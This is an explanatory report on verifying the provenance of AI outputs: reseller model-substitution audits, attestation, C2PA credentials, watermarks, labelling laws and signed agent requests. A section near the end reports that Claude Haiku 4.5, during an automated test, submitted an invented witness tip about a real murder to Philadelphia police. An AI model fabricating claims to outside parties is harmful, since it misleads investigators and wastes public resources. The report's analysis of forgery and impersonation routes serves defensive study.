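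A correct model name didn't guarantee normal performance either. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official service but only about 37% through each reseller, even though its fingerprint matched at all three. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with little or no time to reason, which is cheaper. If so, a truthful seal naming Gemini 2.5 Flash would not have revealed the problem. A seal would also need to cover settings such as reasoning time.

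These figures don't describe the whole market. The researchers chose three unofficial resellers, partly for their popularity, and four of the original 17 had closed by the time the paper was finished. A bank that buys from a large cloud company under contract is in a different position.

### A more sensitive test

Honest providers also use different randomness settings, penalise repetition to different degrees and add their own instructions. A test that counts every difference as substitution will wrongly flag many of them, but allowing for all these differences may leave it able to detect very little.

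Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to separate the two effects. Their auditor needs a copy of the model's weights, and uses it to measure how surprising each returned token is. Let s be a token's surprise (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it), H the surprise the model would expect at that point, and v the variance of that surprise. Each answer gets a score:

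- z = sum of (s − H) over all tokens / square root of the sum of v

Answers from the model itself should score near zero. A provider's settings shift all the scores together, so the auditor adjusts the assumed level of randomness until the scores balance around zero. An answer from another model should still stand out after this adjustment. The auditor counts the answers scoring above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings normally produce. In one test, that limit was 7 out of 200. If a provider had substituted 10% of those 200 answers, the auditor would have needed at least eight high scores to detect it, presumably most of them from the 20 substitutes.

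The researchers tried this on 26 endpoints that served two open-weight models and appeared honest based on public information and a short check. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. One that often substituted another model would probably have shown a much higher rate, so the result is mildly reassuring about ordinary hosting companies.

Each audit used 200 requests, cost under 16 cents in fees and took up to eight minutes on one graphics processor. The researchers tested 16 combinations of substitute model and type of request. In 13 of them, when a provider substituted 10% of its answers, the method caught it at least 69% of the time. The 2024 test caught no such provider in the trials that compared the two methods.

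The method can fail to detect a substitute in most audits. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its own developer, the test caught it at most 7% of the time with long answers and default settings, even when it wrote a quarter of the answers. The test can also flag a provider that has not swapped the model. One provider openly adds its own instructions to every request, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The test would probably flag the bank's chatbot for the same reason if a customer audited it through the chat window.

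Outsiders can't use this method on a model whose weights are secret, unless the developer runs it for them. Like LLMmap, it describes how a service behaves over many requests and can't establish which model wrote a particular answer.

### Hardware attestation

To get evidence about a single response, the provider can run the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor designed to stop the machine's operator from reading or changing what runs inside. When the software starts, it creates a pair of signing keys, one public and one private. The hardware computes a hash of the software and signs a report containing the hash and the public key, using a key that traces back to the chip's maker. The software then signs each response with its private key.

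A verifier checks the report, compares the hash with that of the software it expects, and uses the key to check the response's signature. This shows which program signed the response. To show which model ran, the program or the report must also include a hash of the weights. Otherwise the operator could load a different model into the approved program.

Several services already offer signed receipts of this kind. NanoGPT lets customers request one for chats that ran in protected hardware. Phala's receipt contains hashes of the exact request and response, but the protected program that signs it is a gateway, which may pass the request to another company's computers. Phala warns that the receipt alone is only the gateway's assertion about that company. The customer has to fetch and check separate evidence about the machine that ran the model, and the amount available varies by provider.

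Customers may not bother to verify signed responses. 0G's *Verifiable Execution* advises that most chat applications don't need to verify each response, and recommends doing so only for uses such as audit logs. 0G accepts that a small share of its network's signed responses will go unverified.

According to Cai and colleagues, attestation causes less slowdown than cryptographic proof, but the provider must have the right hardware and agree to use it. The verifier also has to trust the chip's maker and the security of its keys.

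### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The provider commits to a set of weights by publishing something like a hash. For each response, it then generates a proof that those weights produce this output from this input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the burden of generating proofs with existing systems as prohibitive for the provider, and proposes a lighter method. Even a perfect proof refers only to the committed weights. The laboratory still has to confirm that the commitment belongs to its model, or the bank will have proof only that some unknown model ran correctly.

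### Activation records and repeated runs

The provider can instead keep a small record of the calculation for somebody to check later, which takes less computation. As a model processes text, it produces large sets of intermediate numbers called activations. TOPLOC, a method that Jack Min Ong and colleagues published in 2025, condenses some of these into a compact record. An auditor with the same weights runs the prompt and response through the model and compares the activations with the record. The comparison has to allow small differences because different processors round numbers differently.

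Auditing a response takes less work than generating it, because a model can process a finished text in one pass but has to write a new one token by token. A dishonest provider could exploit this by having a small model write the answer, then passing the text through the large model once to create a genuine-looking record. To catch this, the auditor would also have to check that the large model was likely to write such an answer, for example with a score like the one Mei and colleagues use.

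EigenAI takes a stricter approach and repeats the whole calculation. Alves and colleagues describe a system that always produces the same output from the same input, partly by running on one type of graphics processor. The operator publishes an encrypted log of each request and response. During a set period, anyone can demand a repeat run inside protected hardware. If the outputs differ, the operator can face a financial penalty.

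This requires little extra computing as long as few people demand a rerun. But it restricts the provider's choice of hardware, and a false response goes unnoticed if nobody challenges it in time. The bank would also have to accept having its customers' conversations published, even in encrypted form.

### A countersignature from the developer

The laboratory knows the model best, but its signature on the model's files doesn't show which files the cloud company later used to answer the bank. Some developers already sign their models. NVIDIA, for example, signs each version in its catalogue, with a list of hashes for all the files. The cloud company can use this to confirm that it downloaded the genuine weights.

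In a draft, Sharif tries to connect the two using signed weights, signing keys tied to particular running copies of a model, and a signature on each response. How much this proves depends on who controls the key. A key that the laboratory simply gives to the cloud company proves no more than the one Moonshot could have given Fireworks. The laboratory could instead release a key only to protected hardware that has proved it loaded the signed weights. The countersignature would then rest on that attestation and on the laboratory's confirmation that the weights are its own.

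Alternatively, the laboratory can run the model itself and sign the responses, with the cloud company acting only as a relay. The bank then doesn't have to rely on the cloud company's honesty, but it still has to trust the laboratory, which could run a cheaper version of its own model or change the model without telling anyone. If the cloud company runs the model on ordinary hardware, the laboratory never sees the calculation. It would have to check an activation record or repeat the run before its countersignature added any evidence of which model ran.

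### When the bank edits the answer

A legal notice that the bank adds to an answer affects both the laboratory's signature and the other kinds of evidence, because all of them concern the original text or the service as a whole. The table therefore shows what a verifier would need.

| Evidence | What still works after the edit |
|---|---|
| Provider's seal or developer's countersignature | The signature is valid for the original text, if the bank kept it |
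| Hardware receipt | It matches the original text, or the edited text if the bank's editing software ran inside the protected program |
| Cryptographic proof | It is valid for the original text, unless the proof also covers the editing step |
| Activation record or repeated run | Both need the original prompt and response |
| Statistical audit | It works if the auditor queries the cloud company directly |

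The bank can therefore confirm which model ran, as long as it checks each response before editing it and keeps a copy of the original. Convincing the customer is harder. If the bank added a notice, it can easily mark it off so that the customer's software can check the rest. But if the bank removed something, such as another customer's name or dangerous advice, showing the customer the original would defeat the purpose of the edit.

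The prompt can also complicate verification, because the bank adds hidden instructions to each customer's question. EigenLabs signs the full prompt, so the bank would have to reveal those instructions before the customer could check the signature. Flores's seal contains only a hash of the request, so the customer could check the signature on the answer without seeing the instructions, but couldn't confirm which question the model had received.

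AIRP also doesn't let the bank include evidence from two parties. If the bank seals the edited answer under its own name, it can't attach the cloud company's seal as well, because a verifier must reject any response with more than one seal in its header. The customer's software would get the model's name from the bank's statement, and the bank would have to send any further evidence separately.

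## Signed images, audio and video

A media file can carry a signed record of how it was made, and the record can preserve the developer's signature even after the deployer edits the file. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A C2PA signature identifies the product that made or last edited the file, such as a camera or a video generator. The standard doesn't require anyone to compare that signature with the name of the account that posts the file. The record is also often lost before a viewer can check it.

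### What a Content Credential contains

C2PA calls the record a manifest, or a Content Credential when it addresses the public. In version 2.3 of its technical specification, C2PA (2026) gives each manifest three parts:

- **Assertions** are statements about the file, such as when the software created it, what edits somebody made and whether AI was involved.
- **The claim** gives the name of the software or device that produced the manifest and lists a hash of every assertion.
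- **The claim signature** is a public-key signature on the claim.

Suppose the bank makes a video advertisement with the laboratory's video model. In simplified form, the manifest might contain:

```
created assertions:   file hash = 7Qd2Lk...
                      action = created with generative AI
gathered assertions:  author = Bank Marketing Department
claim:                software = Lab Video 3
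                      hashes of the three assertions above
signature:            made with the laboratory's private key
```

The claim lists a hash of each assertion, so one signature protects all the assertions. One assertion must hold a hash of the file itself, which C2PA calls a hard binding. If somebody changes a frame of a video, the hash no longer matches. The manifest usually sits inside the file, so the hash has to skip the bytes that hold it. Software that writes manifests must ensure that changing the skipped bytes can't alter how other programs interpret the file.

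The signer vouches only for the "created" assertions. Anything a person types in, such as the author's name, belongs among the "gathered" assertions. The signature protects these from alteration but does not confirm that they are true. DKIM likewise protects the From field from alteration without confirming that it is accurate.

A DKIM verifier fetches the signer's public key from the DNS, but a C2PA verifier finds it in the file, inside a certificate. The certificate is a certificate authority's signed statement that the key belongs to a particular company. The verifier accepts the certificate if it can trace the certificate to an authority on C2PA's trust list or another list the verifier uses. Each manifest has exactly one signer, whereas an email can have several DKIM signatures.

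A manifest normally stops being valid when its certificate expires. To prevent this, the signer can get a time stamp from a trusted outside service to prove that the signature existed while the certificate was valid.

Version 2.3 also added a way to attach a manifest to plain text as a string of invisible characters. This could help with whole documents, but a reader who copied one sentence would either lose the manifest or have text that no longer matched the manifest's hash.

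### What happens after an edit

Suppose the bank opens the laboratory's video in editing software that supports C2PA and adds a legal notice. The software writes a new manifest that describes the edit and lists the original video as an "ingredient". It should also keep the laboratory's manifest in the file. The newest manifest is the active one, and only its hash has to match the edited video.

A viewer can then see that the video began with the laboratory's model. But the file normally doesn't include the original video, so later verifiers can't check whether the laboratory's manifest matched it. According to C2PA, the editing software makes this check when it adds the original as an ingredient, and records the result in the new manifest. Later verifiers have to trust that record, a requirement that also held back ARC in email. DKIM2's recipes would let a mail receiver reconstruct the original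 message, but C2PA's list of edits only describes what changed.

An editor can delete some assertions from earlier manifests, for example to hide who filmed police violence. The new claim must declare the deletion, and the editor can't delete the hash of the file or the list of edits.

Many programs don't support C2PA. If somebody crops a video in one of these and then reopens it in a program that does, there is no record of the crop. C2PA treats whoever signs the next manifest as implicitly vouching for the crop.

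### How a verifier checks the file

The main checks are:

1. Find the active manifest, which is the last one in the file's collection.
2. Reject the claim if it doesn't give the name of the software that produced it.
3. Trace the certificate to an accepted authority and test the signature.
4. Check that the certificate was in date and look for evidence that its issuer has revoked it.
5. Recompute the hash of each assertion and compare it with the claim.
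6. Recompute the hash of the file and compare it with the hard binding.

If a file contains two separate collections of manifests, the verifier ignores both, except in PDFs, where later updates can add their own collections. Ignoring both stops two programs from each choosing a different collection, which prevents the trick that forgers tried in email with two From fields. However, the file then looks like one that never had a manifest.

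C2PA distinguishes "valid" manifests from "trusted" ones. A manifest is valid if its signature is correct and nobody has changed it since it was signed. It is also trusted if the signer's certificate traces back to an accepted authority. Anyone can make their own certificate, so a forger can produce a manifest that is valid but not trusted. The specification is slightly inconsistent here, because it also calls for verifiers to reject a claim whose certificate they can't trace.

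C2PA lets a verifier attribute a valid manifest to whatever software the manifest names, even if the manifest is untrusted. A forger with a homemade certificate could therefore name "Lab Video 3" as the software. Programs that display credentials should not show information from invalid manifests, and must add a warning if they do, but this rule doesn't cover valid manifests that are untrusted.

### Which names the verifier compares

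A person who watches the bank's video on a social media platform may come across four names:

| Name | Where it appears | What a verifier must check |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate holder | In the signing certificate | That the certificate leads to an accepted authority, for a trusted result |
| Generating software | In the claim | That the claim includes a name |
| Stated author | In a gathered assertion | That nobody has changed the assertion |
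| Posting account | On the platform's page | Nothing |

C2PA's rules for checking the claim and its signature don't include a comparison between any two of these names.

For the first two, a certificate authority does some checking before it issues the company's certificate. DigiCert, one such authority, first confirms that the company's name exactly matches its legal registration and that C2PA has listed the product as conforming, according to its *Issue C2PA claim signing certificates*. The verifier relies on the authority to do this properly. If a certified company's software later wrote a rival's product name into its claims, the checks on the claim and signature would not catch it.

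The closest equivalent to DMARC's alignment check would compare the certificate holder with the posting account. C2PA's explainer mentions a similar check as a possible use, in which a platform confirms that a news video came from the same source that posted it, but platforms have no obligation to do this.

Such a comparison wouldn't work well with ordinary manifests anyway. Suppose the bank posts its genuine advertisement, and an impostor using the bank's name posts a fake one that he made with the same video model. Both files have a trusted manifest signed by the laboratory, which matches neither account. A platform would reject both videos if it required a match, and accept both if it required only a trusted signature. Viewers can still learn from the signature that AI made the impostor's video, which would help if he had presented it as real footage of the bank's chief executive.

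### Identity assertions

The mismatch results from C2PA's design. Since version 2.0, the signer has been a "machine", meaning an application, service or device. C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* advises organisations that want to identify themselves to use a separate standard, developed by the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG).

The Creator Assertions Working Group approved version 1.0 of its *Identity Assertion* in September 2024. The specification defines an extra assertion in which a person or organisation proves control of a digital identity and states their role in making the file. The bank could therefore identify itself as the advertiser in a manifest that the laboratory's software signs.

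The Content Authenticity Initiative's *CAWG identity assertions*, part of the documentation for a set of open-source C2PA tools, describes two ways to make an identity assertion. A large organisation such as a news publisher can sign the assertion with its own certificate. An individual can go through an aggregator, a company that collects and verifies evidence of identity such as websites, social media accounts, official documents and professional accreditations.

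An aggregator signs its statement under a decentralised identifier (DID), which is linked to a key that the identifier's owner controls. Anyone can create certain kinds of DID, just as anyone can register a domain such as attacker.example. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion*, a valid signature proves only that the DID's owner signed the statement. If software trusted every valid signature, an attacker could impersonate anyone. The initiative's software therefore trusts only aggregators on a list that its user has set up.

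With a trustworthy identity assertion, a platform could run a comparison much like DMARC's. The bank's video would contain the bank's verified identity, which would match the bank's account. The impostor couldn't produce an assertion with that identity. If an aggregator had verified the bank's account on the same platform, the platform could compare two account names exactly, without judging whether a brand and a company belong together.

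But people often share each other's videos. If a customer downloads the bank's advertisement and posts it from her own account, the identity in the file doesn't match the account, although the file is genuine. Forwarded email causes the same problem for SPF. A platform could show both names, for example "made by the bank, posted by Ana", instead of blocking mismatches. Viewers would then have to notice when an account that looks like the bank's has posted a video without the bank's identity in it.

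### A valid signature on a false claim

A signed statement can be false even if every name matches. On 27 August 2025 Nikon introduced C2PA signing on its Z6III camera, mainly for news organisations and others who need to show that their photographs are trustworthy. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack found that he could make the camera put a valid signature on a false image. The camera's multiple-exposure feature let him bypass the authenticity check, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*.

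Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service, according to an email to customers quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon then decided to revoke every certificate it had issued.

A test like DMARC's would not have caught the false images, because the key belonged to a Nikon camera, the certificate identified it correctly, and a Nikon camera had produced the signature. The same gap helped the hackers who sent email from a university's real system.

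Revocation didn't fully solve the problem either. Horshack showed that other checking websites still accepted the false images, as heise online's *Photo news* reports. C2PA's rules leave several ways for this to happen:

- A verifier may skip the online check for revocation, partly because the query can reveal which file somebody is examining.
- If the certificate's issuer provides no way to ask about revocation, the verifier treats the certificate as good.
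- If a trusted time stamp shows that the signature is older than the revocation, the signature normally remains valid.

Under the time-stamp rule, honest photographers' old pictures keep their credentials when a company revokes a certificate, and so do false images made before the company discovered the flaw. In Flores's scheme, a report of a stolen key cancels old seals too.

C2PA's conformance programme tries to prevent such flaws by reviewing products before they get certificates. The review covers how a product stores its keys and guards against misuse, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. Each product's certificate records which of two assurance levels it received. A verifier could give less weight to a signature from a product at the lower level, but the level wouldn't show whether a particular image was made by exploiting an unknown flaw.

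### How often credentials survive on platforms

In October 2025 the Washington Post generated a video with Sora, OpenAI's video tool, and confirmed that the video had a Content Credential issued by OpenAI. The newspaper then posted it to eight social media platforms with the default settings. In an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, it reported that none of the platforms kept the credential on the video or let users see it. Only YouTube showed any indication that the video was artificial.

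One video isn't enough to estimate precisely how often credentials survive. But if they almost never do, a missing credential is very weak evidence of where a video came from. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, has run two larger tests of a different question, whether platforms label AI content for their users. For *Tech platforms fail to label AI content*, testers published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them (33%).

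The second test, in March 2026, used more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The middle column below shows the results from Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. The right-hand column applies the missing-signature formula to missing labels, assuming that platforms never label human-made content by mistake.

| Platform | AI posts labelled | How strongly a missing label favours human-made content |
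|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% | 3 to 1 |
| YouTube | About 50% | 2 to 1 |
| TikTok | About 33% | 1.5 to 1 |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | 1.2 to 1 |

These figures don't measure how many files kept their credentials. A platform can read a credential, show a label and then delete the credential, or it can keep the credential without showing a label.

Some labels were missing because platforms looked for different kinds of data. Images from Meta's AI tool carried a standard marker in their ordinary metadata instead of a C2PA manifest. According to *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, by IPTC, the news industry body that defines the marker, Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's manifests but not Google's.

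The record can also disappear before the upload. In another test, Indicator found that saving an AI video to a laptop and uploading it elsewhere removed the metadata, as did cropping. So even a platform that preserved every credential it received would miss many AI videos.

YouTube's published policy covers only part of what a manifest can contain. YouTube adds a disclosure when valid Content Credentials indicate that AI made the entire video. An advertisement that mixed filmed and generated scenes might not qualify, although the uploader could still declare the AI content.

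### Recovering a lost manifest with a watermark

A watermark can help recover a manifest that a platform has stripped. The software that makes the video hides an identifier in the picture or sound as a faint pattern, and the company keeps a copy of the manifest in an online repository. A verifier who finds the video without its manifest can read the identifier and look up the copy. C2PA calls this a soft binding. A soft binding can instead use a fingerprint, which software calculates from the content itself and compares with stored fingerprints.

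The recovered manifest rarely passes the full check, because platforms usually compress or resize videos and the copy no longer matches the hash in the manifest. C2PA acknowledges that a verifier can't tell from a mismatch whether somebody has altered the file or the search has found the wrong manifest. The verifier has to report a failure in both cases. For these reasons, C2PA doesn't allow a soft binding to replace a hard one. If the manifest includes a small preview image, a person can still compare it with the video and decide whether they show the same thing.

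A watermark can also suggest which company's system made an image when there is no manifest. SynthID, a watermark that Google developed and OpenAI now also uses, can survive screenshots. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Gets Serious About Detecting Fake Images* (2026) mentions a photography competition that disqualified its winner after someone found a SynthID mark in the image.

A watermark is weaker evidence of origin than a signature, mainly because it survives changes. Suppose somebody generates a picture of a bank branch with an AI laboratory's tool, then uses an image editor to add a sign saying that the branch has closed. The watermark may still be detectable, so a viewer could wrongly conclude that the laboratory's model produced the sign. A signature would fail verification once the edited picture was saved.

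Misattribution is also easier with watermarks than with signatures. A signature either matches or doesn't, but a watermark detector tests whether a pattern is strong enough to count, so it can make mistakes. The warning that attackers can imitate text watermarks probably applies to images too. If an attacker copied the watermark from a genuine image onto a different one, a verifier that trusted it would attribute the second image to the wrong company or retrieve the first image's genuine manifest.

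OpenAI attaches both a manifest and a watermark to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. One reason it gives is that the manifest can provide more detail, while the watermark can last longer.

### Developers' checking tools

In May 2026, OpenAI opened a public website that checks uploaded files for a trusted C2PA manifest from OpenAI or a watermark such as SynthID. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* describes the site as a preview for images, but it now also accepts audio files and PDFs.

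Developers can run the same kind of check from their own software. In the sample result that OpenAI's *Content provenance* provides, the C2PA part contains:

- outcome: detected
- validation state: trusted
- issuer: OpenAI OpCo, LLC
- model: gpt-image
- time of generation: 27 July 2026, 18:34

The SynthID check on the same sample finds nothing. One mark can therefore be detected without the other, which is a good reason to look for both.

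In effect, a tool like this compares the certificate holder with a fixed name. Somebody who uses OpenAI's tool wants to know whether the file came from OpenAI, so OpenAI is the claimed origin and the tool checks the manifest against it. Flores's verifier also takes the expected name from the user rather than from the output. The result concerns only the developer. If the bank had made its advertisement with OpenAI's model, the tool could confirm that OpenAI's system produced the file, but it would give the same result for the impostor's video.

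A positive result also may not mean that AI generated the content, because OpenAI describes its signals as applying to content "processed by OpenAI tools", which could include a retouched photograph. A negative result is weak evidence that a file was made without AI, since the file may have lost its manifest and watermark or come from another company's model.

OpenAI also watermarks the wording of text with a method called textGrain. The company says this supports compliance with the EU's AI Act, but it doesn't list plain text among the formats for the public tool.

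### What the law requires a label to name

European and Californian law now both require hidden labels on AI-generated media, but only California requires them to include a company's name. The main rules are:

| Rule | Name required in the label | In force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2): marks that software can detect | None | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
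| EU code of practice | None, but it encourages companies to include their own name and the system's | Voluntary, published 10 June 2026 |
| California, hidden disclosure | The provider, and the system's name and version, where feasible and reasonable | 2 August 2026 |
| California, visible disclosure | None | 2 August 2026 |

In the EU, an amending law known as the AI Omnibus gave older systems their extra four months to comply (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) reports that AB 853, an amendment signed in October 2025, moved the date California's act takes effect from 1 January to August 2026.

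Under the EU rules, the developer of an AI system must mark the system's output, while the deployer must label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. According to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI generated content*, the code of practice covers both sets of duties and has now been formally recognized as adequate. Neither set requires a signature linking the bank's name to its video.

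California's act applies to generative AI systems that people in the state can access and that have more than one million monthly users. The hidden disclosure must also include the time of creation and a unique identifier, and the provider's tool must be able to detect it (Mayer Brown, 2025). The provider must offer that tool to the public for free. Users can choose whether to include the visible disclosure, which only has to identify the content as AI-generated, so a viewer who relies on it may not learn the company's name.

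According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, the act defines a provider as whoever "creates, codes or otherwise produces" the AI system. For the bank's advertisement, that would normally be the laboratory, so the name the act requires would differ from the one viewers see. The definition may be harder to apply when one company builds its model on another's, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. The act's disclosure duties don't apply to Cursor's model, however, because they cover images, video and audio but not text.

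The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*, as amended, will extend to large online platforms on 1 January 2027. From that date, websites that host AI systems must not knowingly offer one that leaves out the required disclosures. From 1 January 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders will have to give users the option of a hidden disclosure that includes the manufacturer's name. These dates may change again, since lawmakers were already considering amendments in August 2026, the month the act took effect.

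## Signed requests from AI agents

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. The police didn't know this until Anthropic told them on 7 October. A signature on the request could have identified the sender when the tip arrived, but it wouldn't have shown that the tip was false. Several drafts now describe how AI agents could sign their requests. The main one, Web Bot Auth, authenticates an address much as DKIM authenticates a domain, but doesn't compare that address with any other name.

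### The false tip in Philadelphia

The model submitted the tip during an automated test. Anthropic had instructed it to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). One page was about a real killing and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer. Its instructions didn't prohibit submitting forms, though they did prohibit logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive.

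Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. It notified the police nine days after that. The police then found the tip in the website's records, where it had gone to spam and never reached them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They called the delay unacceptable.

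If Anthropic's test software had signed the request and the police website had checked the signature, the website could have recorded that the supposed witness was software using one of Anthropic's keys. The police would then have known whom to call. The website could also have refused tips from automated senders. But since nobody was reading the tip, a signature would have made a difference only if the website's software had acted on it.

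DMARC's matching test would not have helped, because the message claimed to come from a witness and did not name an organisation. The signature would have supplied that name.

### How Web Bot Auth signs a request

A web request has a method (GET to read a page, POST to send data), a path, some header fields and sometimes a body, such as the contents of a form. One header field, User-Agent, names the software that sent the request. Websites have long used this field and the sender's IP address to recognise automated visitors. But anyone can put any name in User-Agent, and many unrelated customers of a cloud company may use its IP addresses.

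Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the alternative that an IETF working group is developing under the name Web Bot Auth. The agent signs each request with a private key, and its operator publishes the matching public key on a website. If the bank's assistant asked an airline to refund a ticket, the request might look like this, with the random-looking values shortened:

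```
POST /refunds HTTP/1.1
Host: airline.example
User-Agent: BankAssistant/2.0
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://bank.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
                 created=1796083200; expires=1796083500;
                 keyid="poqkLG..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:jdq0Sq...:

ticket=AX4471&action=refund
```

The airline uses the Signature-Agent field to find the bank's public keys. Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the signature covers and the times when the signature becomes valid and expires. The "@authority" entry stands for the site's hostname, here airline.example.

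| Part of the request | Does the signature cover it? |
|---|---|
| Hostname of the site, or the full web address | Yes, at least one of the two |
| Signature-Agent | Yes |
| Start and expiry times, and the key's fingerprint | Yes |
| Method and path | Only if the agent adds them |
| Body | Only if the agent adds a hash of it |
| User-Agent | Only if the agent adds it |

The signature on the refund request above has only the minimum coverage, so it is valid for any method, path or body sent to airline.example until it expires. If the bank's agent signs a request to read the airline's timetable, a dishonest employee at a company that relays the traffic could copy the signature and attach it to his own refund request, and the airline would find the signature valid. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours, far longer than the five minutes Flores allows for a signed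 model response.

The draft doesn't require a hash of the body because most automated requests only read pages, and agents would otherwise have to hold every body in memory before sending it. In the Philadelphia case, a signature with minimum coverage would have been evidence that Anthropic's software had contacted the police website, but not that the software had written those words.

A site can refuse an unsigned request and ask the agent to sign it. It can also ask for a random value that the agent must use only once. An airline could reasonably require both this value and a hash of the request body before it considers a refund.

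### What the website checks

To verify the bank's request, the airline's software does the following:

1. Read the three signature fields. If they are malformed, the airline can return an error.
2. Check that the tag is "web-bot-auth".
3. Fetch the bank's key directory, a file of public keys at a fixed path on bank.example, unless a current copy is already in storage. The airline must fetch it over an encrypted connection and must not follow a redirect to another address.
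4. Find the key whose fingerprint matches "keyid".
5. Rebuild the signed text from the request, test the signature and check the times.
6. Attribute the request to the address of the directory.

The airline has to store each key with the address it came from. Otherwise an attacker could send an honest request as attacker.example, so that the airline stored his key, and then send a second request that named bank.example but used the same key. Searching by fingerprint alone, the airline would find the attacker's key, conclude that the signature was valid and attribute the request to the bank. The bank could not detect this, because the airline would never have contacted the bank's website.

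The airline may find the signature valid or invalid, or it may be unable to decide, for example because the bank's website is down. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat this last case as a separate result.

An unsigned request, by contrast, gives the airline no information about the sender. Web Bot Auth has no policy record in which the bank could promise to sign all its requests, so the airline can't judge how suspicious a missing signature is.

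Web Bot Auth also has no way to revoke a stolen key immediately. The bank can delete the key from its directory, but each site will accept the key until the site's stored copy of the directory expires. The draft's sample directory lets sites keep a copy for a day.

A valid signature shows that someone holding a key published at bank.example signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it gives no information about who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. As with DKIM, the owner of attacker.example can publish a directory and sign valid requests.

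### Whether anything compares the signer with the User-Agent

None of the steps in the Web Bot Auth draft compares the signer with the name in the User-Agent field. An impostor can write "BankAssistant/2.0" there, sign as attacker.example and get a valid result. This won't deceive a site that relies on the signer's address. But if a site has an old rule that admits BankAssistant and a new rule that requires a valid signature, the impostor would satisfy both.

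If sites required the name in the User-Agent field to match the signer's, they would turn away many honest agents. Many agents operate an ordinary browser such as Chromium and give the browser's name in that field so that pages display properly.

The closest thing to a comparison is the optional "expected-user-agent" field in a related draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026). The draft defines a public file in which an agent's operator describes the agent, and the field lists the User-Agent names that the agent normally uses. A site could check a request against this list, although the field's definition includes no instruction to do so.

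Such a check would catch mistakes but not impostors, because the signer supplies both names. The owner of attacker.example can list "BankAssistant/2.0" as an expected name in his own file, then use that name in his requests. DMARC avoids this problem because the From field, unlike the name "BankAssistant", contains a domain, and only the owner of that domain can authorise a signature for it.

The same difficulty affects robots.txt, the file in which a website lists which pages each crawler may fetch. The file identifies crawlers by short names such as "ExampleBot". A site that gives ExampleBot special access needs to know which domain owns that name, which a signature can't prove.

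A site can avoid the problem by ignoring the User-Agent field and deciding in advance which signers to accept. An airline that has an agreement with the bank can put bank.example on a list and check each signer's address against that list. This works between companies that know each other, as Flores's scheme does for model responses. It wouldn't have worked for the Philadelphia police, who had no reason to expect a visit from Anthropic.

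### How far Web Bot Auth has got

The working group's first version of the draft is dated 1 September 2026, and Meunier and Major intend it to become an IETF standard. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites and so could check signatures for them. Major works for Google, and an Amazon employee co-wrote the related draft.

Some signed traffic already exists. Meunier and Major let sites accept an older form of the Signature-Agent field because some deployed systems still send it. Cloudflare also runs a public demonstration server. Neither fact shows how many agents sign their requests or how many sites check the signatures.

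### The call for a "DMARC for agents"

In June 2026, Amoroso and Garcia-Tobar called for a "DMARC for agents". Their publisher has a commercial interest in the idea, and Garcia-Tobar co-founded Valimail, a DMARC vendor, so their proposal is weak evidence that websites want such a standard.

Web Bot Auth provides an authenticated address, but unlike DMARC, it has no required field for the claimed name, no matching rule, no published policy for failures and no reports. Two individual drafts, ApertoID and DNSid, try to supply some of these parts. Both cite DMARC as a model, but they connect the agent to an organisation in different ways.

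### ApertoID: a key under the claimed domain

In ApertoID, the verifier looks for the agent's key under the domain that the agent claims to represent. Ferro (2026), in *ApertoID*, defines two kinds of DNS record for this. If the bank runs its own refund agent, it might publish these, with the key shortened:

```
_apertoid.bank.example TXT
  "v=APERTOID1; p=reject; rua=mailto:agents@bank.example"

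refunds._apertoid.bank.example TXT
  "v=APERTOID1; url=https://agent.bank.example/refunds;
   k=ed25519; pk=2TmyMj...; type=ai; exp=1803000000"
```

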